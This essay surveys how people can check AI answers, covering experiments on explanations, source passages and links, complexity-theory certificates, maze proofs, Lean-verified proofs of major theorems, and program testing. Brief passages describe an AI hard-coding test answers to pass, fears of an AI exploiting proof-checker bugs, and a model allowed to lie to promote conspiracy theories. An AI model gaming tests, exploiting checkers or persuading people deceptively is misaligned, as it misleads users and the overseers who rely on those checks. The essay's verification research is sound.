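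A simple calculation shows how the two limits work. Suppose a person always accepts the AI's right answers and catches a share r of its wrong ones, which they then solve unaided with accuracy h. If the AI's accuracy is a, the pair's accuracy is a + (1 − a)rh. An explanation that raises r from r₀ to r₁ therefore adds (1 − a)h(r₁ − r₀). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, three invented readers might compare as follows:

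| Reader | Accuracy on the AI's errors (h) | Errors caught without explanation (r₀) | Errors caught with explanation (r₁) | Pair's accuracy without | Pair's accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 10% | 10% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 20% | 80% | 82.4% | 89.6% |
| Expert | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The explanation helps most when the reader can recognise an error that they would not have found alone. The same person can be in any of the three rows, depending on the question. The calculation leaves out two effects seen in the experiments. A persuasive explanation can reduce the share of errors that people catch, as the written explanations did in the tutoring study. An explanation can also save an expert time without improving their accuracy, as the passage about Thoreau did.

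An explanation can also include the knowledge that a novice lacks. In the river puzzle, a reminder that the rule applies to both banks is enough, because the reader can check it against the puzzle's wording. But a person who cannot read scans cannot judge a claim that a certain shadow is abnormal unless they can check it against a source they have reason to trust.

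## Explanations that bring in outside evidence

When a person does not know enough to judge an AI's answer, a source they trust can supply the missing information. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. It can write an argument for this answer, or it can show a sentence from an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The model could have argued just as fluently for Munich, but the encyclopedia sentence is evidence because it was written before anyone asked the question and its wording does not depend on which city the model names.

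Language models can argue persuasively for either side of a question, so a person who merely finds a model's argument convincing has learned little about whether its conclusion is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Average belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it. These average changes showed no consistent advantage for the truth, but arguing against a theory produced more large changes of belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments in favour.

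When a model describes what a source says, that description is still part of the model's argument and can be wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT to defend the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT replied that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks third, when he actually ranks fifth. To catch the mistake, a reader would need the Wikipedia passage itself, not just ChatGPT's account of it.

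### Why the same format can succeed or fail

In Fok and Weld's film review example, the AI answers "positive" and highlights a few favourable phrases, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A highlighted sentence about Einstein's birthplace has the same format, but it states the answer.

A review's verdict depends on the whole text, so a few favourable phrases can appear in either a positive or a negative review. The choice of phrases also matters, because the reader could have seen at once that "positive" was wrong if the AI had highlighted the reviewer's closing words.

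The two cases also differ in what information the reader already has. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, suggest that highlights in a review only point to words the reader can already see, whereas a passage about Einstein gives them new knowledge. In the notation used for loans, an explanation computed from the features X cannot change the probabilities of the outcome Y. A passage W from outside can, like the telephone call that told the loan officer about lost jobs, because P(Y | X, W) may differ from P(Y | X). If X is only the question "Where was Einstein born?", one trusted sentence can make a reader who didn't know the answer nearly certain of it.

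### What a check against a source requires

Outside evidence has to come from a reliable source. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the fact-checking experiment from *Show me the evidence*, along with the claims and documents that participants saw. In one case, the AI judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. One of the two documents for this claim came from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags and so has an interest in making other brands sound dangerous. A careful reader could still reject the claim, because the company acknowledges in the document that not all tea bags contain plastic. But the reader couldn't tell from the text alone whether its figure of 11.6 billion plastic particles from a single bag is accurate.

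The passage also has to support the answer. In the experiment by González and colleagues, an AI answered that the patron saint of adoptive parents is Saint Anthony of Padua. Its evidence was a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar, which did not mention adoption. The AI also answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams. According to the passage, 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted the answer even though the passage gave the correct number. Plausible passages that did not answer the question accounted for 60 to 65% of people's mistakes, and passages that echoed the question's wording accounted for another 30 to 35%.

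Outside evidence exists independently of the AI, but the AI chooses which part of it to show, so a genuine passage can still leave out too much. One claim in Sun's materials comes from a social media post that quotes a Canadian professor, Thomas Homer-Dixon, on windmills that never generate as much energy as it took to build them. The post omits his explanation that this applies to badly placed windmills, and that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

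Finally, the person has to read the evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people links to sources with half of an AI's answers, and 189 never opened one. Reading the evidence is not always enough. The trivia experts rejected the answer "Copernicus" despite a passage that supported it.

### Early experiments with passages

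González and colleagues recruited 75 people for each of seven versions of a question-answering system. Each person accepted or rejected the system's answers to 40 questions that people had typed into Google. Half the answers were right. Participants earned 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one they accepted.

Five versions of the system spoke to the user. People who heard only the answer made the correct decision 57.2% of the time. Adding the system's confidence, adjusted to match its real accuracy, raised this to 68.1%. Adding the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer raised it to 75.6%. Adding a whole spoken paragraph raised it to only 70.4%, but showing the same paragraph on a screen gave the best result, 77.6%, probably because readers can go back over the text. People who saw the paragraph on a screen also accepted 30% of wrong answers,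 compared with 40% for people who heard only the answer and the confidence.

Highlights in beer reviews, by contrast, had given no benefit beyond that of a confidence figure. But the study design probably overstates the benefit of passages, because the researchers first removed questions where the answer was right but the passage failed to justify it. The task was also easier than answering the questions, because someone could reject "30 teams" without finding the right number.

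Si and colleagues compared showing people passages with showing them a model's explanation of the same passages. They divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. The claims were hard to check because their writers had tried to fool readers and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. For each claim, one group saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, about 1,900 words in all. Another group saw a short verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs.

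People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, and people took 1 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. Explanations led to higher accuracy than passages only when ChatGPT's verdict was right, which it was on 78% of the claims. On those claims, people were right 87% of the time with explanations and 79% with passages. When the verdict was wrong, people were right only 35% of the time with explanations, compared with 54% with passages and 49% with the claims alone.

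The passages kept people from following ChatGPT's mistakes but did little to help them work out the truth on those claims, since 54% is barely better than guessing. One reason may be that the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary sentences for only 81.5% of claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it was not.

Overall accuracy can also be higher with explanations even when they make errors harder to catch. In this experiment, people's accuracy with explanations was 8 percentage points higher when the AI's verdict was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences held for other models, overall accuracy would be higher with explanations whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time.

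### Links to sources

Kim and colleagues had 308 participants each answer eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

| What Theta provided | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
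| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but the effect was modest. Even with links and no explanation, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reading the sources, because people who chose to click may already have been more careful or more doubtful. The sources were also unusually good. The researchers found that all of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's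 wrong answers. Fabricated or irrelevant sources might have made those answers look more credible.

Some explanations could be recognized as wrong without any outside source because they contradicted themselves. In one, Theta generated the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions therefore helped, but most people still missed or ignored them. Si and colleagues also found that people without passages caught bad explanations mainly through contradictions, which accounted for 41% of the cases they caught.

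### Passages, full articles and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the study's location or main finding, and about 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer but not the article.

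| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows are approximations calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), because most answers were right and the people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. But the people with explanations caught only about two in five wrong answers. The people with three paragraphs caught the most, partly because they rejected more answers, both right and wrong. If right and wrong answers are given equal weight, accuracy is about 82% with either the paragraphs or the full article, and 69% with the explanations.

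The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that explanations do. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced objections anyway, so participants had some reason to trust what looked like an independent check.

### Evidence on the same page

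*Show me the evidence* made the evidence easier to reach by having two short excerpts open on the same page as each claim. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty. A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, all participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

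In this setting, 64% of people opened both excerpts for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates. But explanations made people less likely to open every excerpt. Without one, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations.

All three groups had the excerpts, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Some of the difference between right and wrong verdicts may come from other cues, such as how certain the AI said it was or how believable the claim sounded. The researchers withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source instead,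 which would make a precise but false figure persuasive.

Sun's thesis reports no second group of participants, so the two publications count as one experiment.

### Where the experiments disagree

How often people look at the evidence varies widely between experiments. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link for 26% of the answers that had one, far less often than people opened the excerpts in *Show me the evidence*. The excerpts were short and took one click, whereas a link led to a whole web page, which many people may have thought wasn't worth the time. The setting also matters. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they checked sources 64% of the time when it provided them.

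The experiments agree more closely on how evidence compares with a model's explanation. The table shows how often people caught the AI's wrong answers or, in *Show me the evidence*, declined to use them:

| Experiment | Evidence only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 54% | 35% | 43% |
| Kim and colleagues | 32% | 17% | 23% |
| Irons and colleagues, three paragraphs | 81% | 41% | not tested |
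| *Show me the evidence* | 64% | not tested | 61% or 68% |

People caught more errors with evidence than with an explanation in all three experiments that compared them. How often they caught errors varied mainly with the task. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which is why participants trusted Theta's wrong answers more than its right ones even without support. Their figures also include all participants, most of whom never opened a link. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had barely looked at the supporting information, so their figures describe people who used it.

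Results differed when people had both the evidence and an explanation. Adding an explanation to the evidence reduced the share of errors caught in Si's and Kim's experiments. In *Show me the evidence*, that share fell slightly with explanations of the verdict and rose slightly with explanations of uncertainty, but neither change was significant. Chance could account for some of the difference, especially with only 16 people in each of Si's groups. Another possible reason is how easily people could compare the explanation with the evidence. The explanations in *Show me the evidence* quoted the excerpts beside them, so a reader could compare the two in seconds. In Si's experiment, the explanations cited the relevant paragraphs, but these averaged 188 words each. Kim's participants would have had to leave the page. None of these experiments tested this by changing only the distance between an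 explanation and its evidence.

### Answers that need several passages

Many answers combine facts from several places, so no single passage is enough to check them. One of Si's claims is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A passage about Voyager 2 flying past in 1989 confirms one visit but does not rule out others. The reader needs a second passage to learn that Neptune has 14 known moons. If an AI has an independent 90% chance of finding each passage, it finds everything the reader needs 81% of the time when an answer requires two passages, and 59% of the time when it requires five.

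The reader also has to put the facts together correctly. When Si and colleagues told ChatGPT to argue against the Neptune claim, it wrote that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13" and counted proposals for future missions as visits. Sun's materials include a subtler case, the claim that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. According to one excerpt, an average scone contains a fifth of the recommended calories for women and a sixth for men. According to the other, the largest scone in a survey contained 37.8% for women and 30.2% for men. Someone who read only the first excerpt would probably reject the claim. After reading both, they would still have to notice that "can" makes the largest scone the relevant one, and then decide whether the claim is true if it holds only for women.

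Irons and colleagues looked separately at answers of this kind. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations (p = 0.02). They also scored higher than people with three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The result does fit the task, because three paragraphs may confirm every threat to an animal that the AI lists, but only the whole article can show that the list is complete. People with three paragraphs tended to reject lists and summaries, perhaps because they could not find full support for them.

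Some systems build an answer from a chain of separate facts. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, studied one that draws on a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, taken from more than 155,000 scientific papers. In one chain, oat bran contains linoleic acid, and linoleic acid is negatively correlated with high cholesterol. Both links could be right without showing that oat bran lowers cholesterol, since oat bran might contain too little of the acid or the correlation might have another cause.

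Lee and colleagues distinguish three ways such an answer can go wrong: the AI may misstate the facts it retrieved, it may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the database may be wrong or incomplete. Comparing the answer with the retrieved facts exposes only the first kind of error. When someone asked an early version of the system why spinach is good for gout, it recognised "gout" but not "spinach", and the only sign of the failure was a missing row in a table. Six people with experience in food science later tried an improved version that let them inspect and correct each step. They knew the field well enough to recognise that the database was incomplete, but they had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the retrieved evidence if they didn't already know it.

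## Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Some problems contain everything needed to check an answer, even when finding that answer takes a very long search. The person checking therefore doesn't have to rely on outside sources, where they can rarely be sure that nothing is missing.

Suppose a school must fit 50 exams into three sessions so that no student has two exams at once. This problem can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each exam and a line, called an edge, between any two exams that share a student. The school needs a 3-colouring, which gives each point one of three colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. Each colour stands for a session.

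There are 3⁵⁰ ways to colour 50 points with three colours, or about 7 × 10²³. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 23 million years, and each extra point would triple the time. Good programs rule out most colourings without trying them and would solve a problem this small quickly, but nobody has found a method that stays fast on every large graph.

If an AI supplies a colouring of a graph, a person can check it in one pass over the edges, which takes 120 comparisons for a graph with 120 edges. The colouring is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without solving the problem again.

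### NP and co-NP

Computer scientists treat a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. They call this polynomial time. Exponential growth, such as 3ⁿ, eventually overtakes any fixed power.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time with the help of a certificate. Formally, a problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every case x,

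the answer to x is "yes" ⟺ V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w

The length of w must also be at most a fixed power of the size of x. For 3-colouring, x is the graph, w is a colouring, and V checks that the two ends of every edge have different colours. A graph has a certificate that passes if and only if it has a 3-colouring.

The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. For some graphs, it is easy to show that three colours are not enough. If four points are all joined to one another, each needs its own colour, and a person can confirm this by looking at six edges. Other graphs need a longer argument, such as a ring of five points all joined to a sixth point in the middle. The middle point uses up one colour, and the other two cannot alternate around a ring of five. Nobody knows whether every graph without a 3-colouring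 has a proof short enough to check in polynomial time.

Computer scientists can translate any problem in NP into 3-colouring in polynomial time, which makes 3-colouring "NP-complete". Short proofs for all the "no" answers would therefore make NP equal to co-NP, and a fast way to find colourings would make P equal to NP. Nobody knows whether either equality holds. A proof that NP and co-NP differ would also show that P and NP differ, because NP would equal co-NP if P equalled NP.

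The computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and doubts that AI will settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). Most experts expect that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson put his own confidence in this at 96%, after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim in November.

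Even if P and NP differ, finding a 3-colouring need not take exponential time. Fok and Weld describe the search as exponential, which fitted a widely used assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of making every condition in a list true when each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower than n.

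The result covers colouring too, because a graph with n points translates into 3-SAT with 3n variables, one for each pairing of a point with a colour. The result makes no practical difference, however. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

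### How mazes differ from graph colouring

Fok and Weld compare solving a maze to colouring a graph, since both take a long search without an explanation and a short check with one. The comparison is loose, because a computer solves mazes quickly. It can spread outward from the entrance and visit each cell once, so a maze of 50 by 50 cells takes at most 2,500 visits. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the work, whereas doubling the number of exams from 50 to 100 squares the number of possible colourings.

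Mazes are hard for people to solve because they have to keep track of which passages they have already tried. Someone checking a drawn route doesn't have to do this. The comparison therefore works if "hard" and "easy" refer to human effort, which is what matters when a person has to decide whether to accept an answer.

A check can also be fast by the standards of complexity theory but slow for a person. Someone who compared one pair of colours per second would need about 35 eight-hour days to check a million edges. A computer could make the comparisons instead, but the person would then have to make sure that the graph was right, for example that no edge was missing between two exams with a student in common.

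### One-sided checks

Fok and Weld conclude that the maze task allows only a one-sided check, because a drawn route can confirm a "yes" but not a "no".

When an AI answers that a flat maze has no solution, it can't show this with a route, but it can highlight a wall. If the exit can't be reached, an unbroken wall must separate it from the entrance. The wall either forms a closed loop around one of them or runs between two points on the maze's outer boundary. A person can follow the wall as easily as a route. If it has no gaps, and the entrance and exit are on opposite sides, no route exists.

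A variation works for places with stairs and bridges, where a route can pass over a wall. The AI shades every spot that someone can reach from the entrance. The person checks that the entrance is shaded, that the exit is not, and that no open passage leads from a shaded spot to an unshaded one. Together these checks show that no route reaches the exit, because someone who starts in the shaded area can't leave it.

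Suppose an AI judges whether each of 100 mazes has a route to the exit. Half do, and the AI is right about 40 of the 50 mazes in each half. It draws a route or a wall to support its answer, and the drawing is valid whenever the answer is right. The person checking the drawings doesn't know this, and searches any maze where the drawing fails. If a route exists, they find it 60% of the time. If they find nothing, they answer "no".

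| What the AI draws | What the person does with "no" answers | Mazes searched | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts them, along with every "yes" | 0 | 80 |
| Routes | Accepts them | 10 | 90 |
| Routes | Searches all of them | 60 | 96 |
| Routes and walls | Checks the walls | 20 | 96 |

Showing routes lets the person confirm 40 "yes" answers, but for all 50 mazes where the AI answered "no", they must either trust the answer or search the maze themselves. Showing walls as well cuts the searching by two-thirds without lowering accuracy.

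Other tasks have the same imbalance but no such easy fix. A person can confirm that a contract contains a penalty clause by reading one sentence, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that it contains none.

### The nearest of three exits

In Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, even if the AI draws a route to every exit, the person still has to trust that each route is the shortest. Suppose the AI says exit A is the nearest and draws a 14-step route to it. To prove this, it would also have to show that exits B and C are each at least 14 steps away.

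A drawn route of 17 steps to B proves only that B is at most 17 steps away, and the AI may have missed an 11-step shortcut. The extra routes can therefore disprove the AI's choice if one of them is shorter than 14 steps, but they cannot prove that the choice is correct.

Mazes without loops are an exception, because only one route connects any two cells unless the walker doubles back, so the drawn routes must be the shortest. Fok and Weld conjecture that three routes would be enough. This could also hold for other mazes in an experiment, because the conjecture is about how well people perform. Three routes would let people catch an AI that drew them correctly but misjudged which was shortest.

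To prove its choice in a maze with loops, the AI can write a number in every cell, following two rules:

- The entrance has the label 0.
- The labels of two adjoining cells differ by at most 1, unless a wall separates them.

Let d(c) be the label of cell c, and let c₀, c₁, …, cₖ be any route of k steps from the entrance to exit B. Each step raises the label by at most 1, so

d(B) = [d(c₁) − d(c₀)] + [d(c₂) − d(c₁)] + … + [d(cₖ) − d(cₖ₋₁)] ≤ k

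If B has the label 17, every route to B therefore takes at least 17 steps. On an 11-step route, the label would have to rise from 0 to 17, so at least one step would raise it by 2 or more and break the second rule.

A certificate for exit A consists of the 14-step route and labels that give B and C at least 14 each, with no routes to B or C. The person doesn't have to trust the labels. If the AI wrote 0 in every cell, the labels would follow both rules but would prove only that each exit is at least 0 steps away. The true distances also follow both rules, so an AI that knows them can always prove a correct choice.

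This certificate takes much more work to check than a route. A maze of 20 by 20 cells has 2 × 20 × 19 = 760 pairs of adjoining cells. For each pair, the person must check that a wall separates the cells or that their labels differ by at most 1. At one pair per second, this takes almost 13 minutes. Many people could find the nearest exit sooner on their own. Even for a computer, checking the labels takes about as much work as calculating the distances.

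A better design could make the certificate easier to check. The AI could leave every cell that is 14 or more steps away blank, and the person could treat the blanks as 14s and skip pairs of blank cells. Showing the labels as bands of colour might also make a jump between labels easier to spot. Without such help, the certificate proves the answer but is of little use to the person who has to decide.

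### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof.

A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now write such proofs. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

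On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read it.

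The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read the whole proof. The certification relied on the kernel, the program that checks every Lean proof. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Using only a fixed set of rules, the kernel works out the object's type and confirms that it matches the statement. It applies the same rules to a proof of 17 million lines as to one of ten.

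*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled in Lean without errors. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

Rubinstein also listed the axioms behind the theorems, which shows whether a proof assumes what it claims to prove. Lean's kernel will accept a one-line "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis if someone first adds the hypothesis as an axiom. Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

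Few people could repeat these checks on their own computers. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory while compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who accept a very long formal proof therefore rely on reports from those who ran the check. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people reported that the code compiled and produced the same exported proof.

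A shorter certificate makes it easier for others to repeat the check. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it in a run that took five hours.

Even the shorter version does not explain in mathematicians' own terms why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but fully proved none of them. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before they understood the argument. This is an extreme case of what Zhang and colleagues call verifiability without transparency.

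### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof matches a formal statement, but people have to make sure the statement means what they think it means. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch is less worried about bugs in Lean than about Lean verifying a different theorem from the one intended.

Xena gives an example of how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Someone might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement is false, but it still compiles because Lean only checks that it is well formed.

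People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that a is larger than c, the statement would be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. The kernel would accept a short proof, and only a person reading the statement would notice that it was not Fermat's theorem.

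The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case for checking. Its formal statement is short and was already in Mathlib, a large, shared, expert-reviewed library of formal mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement the year before, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

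Other theorems are much harder to state. Xena discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. An AI wrote the definitions that determine what the statement means, which run to about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. The strongest evidence that the statement is right, according to Xena, is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

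People who see that a paper comes with verified code can also overestimate how much of the paper the formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary instead.

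The kernel could also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in 2026 in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked.

Using several checkers reduces the risk. If two checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their bugs were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that both accepted it. The calculation fails if they share a flaw, such as a contradiction in Lean's logic. Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. This proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the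 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Lean and Mathlib communities also guarded against hostile code. A Lean file can run other instructions while it compiles, so a malicious one might interfere with the check. The communities exported the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run anything, and gave that data to the checkers.

With these precautions, people had to read only a few lines and had good reasons to trust the checkers. The proof could be millions of lines long because nobody had to read it.

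### Code that passes its tests

Computer programs are harder to check than proofs, even though anyone can run them. People usually test a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers. This check is also one-sided, because one failed test proves that the program is wrong, provided that the test is right, but passing every test proves only that the program works on those inputs.

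Suppose an AI writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The program is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it could pass 199 tests in a row. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Random tests can still provide evidence about how often a program fails. If it fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. Passing 300 tests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under that would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.

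This reasoning holds only if the tests resemble the program's actual use and did not influence how the AI wrote the program. An AI that has seen the tests could write a program that stores the expected answers. That program would pass every test and might fail on all other inputs.

In *Breaking the Cycle of Uncertainty*, De Moura (2025) presents formal proof as an alternative to manual review or partial testing. De Moura created Lean, which can express claims about programs as well as mathematics. A proof can show that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, which is a precise account of what it should do.

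As with Fermat's Last Theorem, someone still has to check that the specification matches what they intend. Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

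For many everyday requests, people can check only part of the answer. If an AI proposes the cheapest way to travel from Leeds to Lisbon, the traveller can confirm that the connections work and that the tickets cost £140. To confirm that no cheaper journey exists, they would need a proof, like the labels in the maze, that every alternative costs at least £140. A list of three more expensive journeys would make the answer look better supported without ruling out a cheaper one.

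## When checking is worth the effort

A person who can check an answer may still decide not to. In the maze with three exits, checking the labels could take almost 13 minutes. Many people would rather accept the AI's answer or look for the nearest exit themselves. A simple model shows when checking is the best choice.

### Three policies

Someone who receives an AI's answer can rely on it without checking, ignore it and solve the problem alone, or check it and solve the problem only if the answer is wrong. Five quantities determine which policy is best:

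- p is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- h is the person's accuracy when working alone.
- B is the value of a right answer.
- k is the cost of solving the problem.
- c is the cost of checking the AI's answer.

The costs cover time and mental effort, in the same units as B. A wrong answer is worth nothing, and for now every check is perfect. The table gives the average payoffs for a hard problem (k = 30) and an easy one (k = 3) when p = 0.2, h = 0.9 and B = 100:

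| Policy | Average payoff | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | (1 − p)B | 80 | 80 |
| Solve | hB − k | 60 | 87 |
| Check | B(1 − p + ph) − c − pk | 92 − c | 97.4 − c |

Someone who checks pays c every time but pays k only for the fifth of problems that the AI gets wrong. On the hard problem, checking is the best policy if c is below 12. In general, checking beats relying when

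c < p(hB − k)

A check helps only when it reveals an error, which happens one time in five. The person then gains 60 by solving the problem.

Without an explanation, the person may have to either rely on the AI or solve the problem themselves. On the hard problem, relying is better, so they accept all the AI's wrong answers. If an explanation lowers c to 5, checking becomes the best policy, and the person accepts none of the wrong answers.

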